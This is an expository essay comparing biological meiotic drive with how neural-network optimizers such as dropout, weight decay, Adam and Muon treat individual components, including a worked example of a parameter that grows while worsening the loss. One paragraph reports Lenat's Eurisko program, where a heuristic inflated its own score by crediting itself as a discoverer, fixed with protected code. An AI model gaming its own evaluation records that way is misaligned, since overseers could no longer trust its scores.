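One reader suggested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. This would make it harder for a group of components to rely on one another, though it could also favor groups with spare copies of each part. The biologist wondered in reply whether the loss itself plays a similar role, but called the idea tenuous. The idea has some merit, because every parameter's slope in gradient descent already comes from the same loss, so the method doesn't need shuffling to give the components a shared objective.

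The same reader offered a closer parallel from outside neural networks. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented rules of thumb and scored each one's worth. Lenat found that one rule had soon reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Its score rose without it doing anything useful, much as a driving gene spreads without helping its carrier. This was possible because Eurisko's rules could change the records that determined their scores. Lenat solved the problem with a small body of protected code that the rules could not modify.

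### What an optimizer would need

To produce a true counterpart of meiotic drive, an optimizer would have to give some component a push that does not come from the shared loss. That push would also have to last as long as the component exists and be stronger than the gradients opposing it.

Such a rule is easy to write. Suppose a useless parameter $c$ adds $\tfrac12c^2$ to the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent shrinks it by 10% per step. Now suppose the optimizer also increases $c$ by 12% of its current size:

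$$c_{t+1} = c_t - 0.1\,c_t + 0.12\,c_t = 1.02\,c_t$$

Starting from 0.01, $c$ reaches 1 after about 233 steps, by which point it has raised the loss by 0.5. Its growth depends on its own size, and it keeps growing even though every step makes the network worse.

The extra term is weight decay with the sign reversed. Ordinary weight decay also changes a parameter in proportion to its size, regardless of how the parameter affects the loss, so in form it is the closest thing to biased transmission in common optimizers. But it shrinks parameters, sometimes useful ones, and so gives no component a way to spread.

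None of the optimizers considered here contains the reversed term. Momentum adds old slopes, Adam divides slopes by positive numbers, and Muon combines slopes within a matrix. A weight can climb for a long time under Muon because of other weights' slopes on the same loss, just as a trait can change because of selection on another trait.

Adam's bias with noisy mini-batches is closer to gene drive, since it can hold a component slightly past its best size for as long as the mini-batches stay equally noisy. But the push comes from unequal weighting of the training examples, and it fades to zero as the component grows. A component with no effect on any example would get no push at all, because its slopes would all be zero, whereas a driving gene with no effect on the organism would still spread, and faster than a harmful one.

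Methods that train many networks side by side are more like natural selection. Frank describes some that occasionally replace a weak network with a copy of a strong one. The copy includes every component of the strong network, so a useless component gains nothing relative to the others. Transmission would be biased if a method built new networks from parts of old ones and included some parts more often than others, regardless of their effect on performance.
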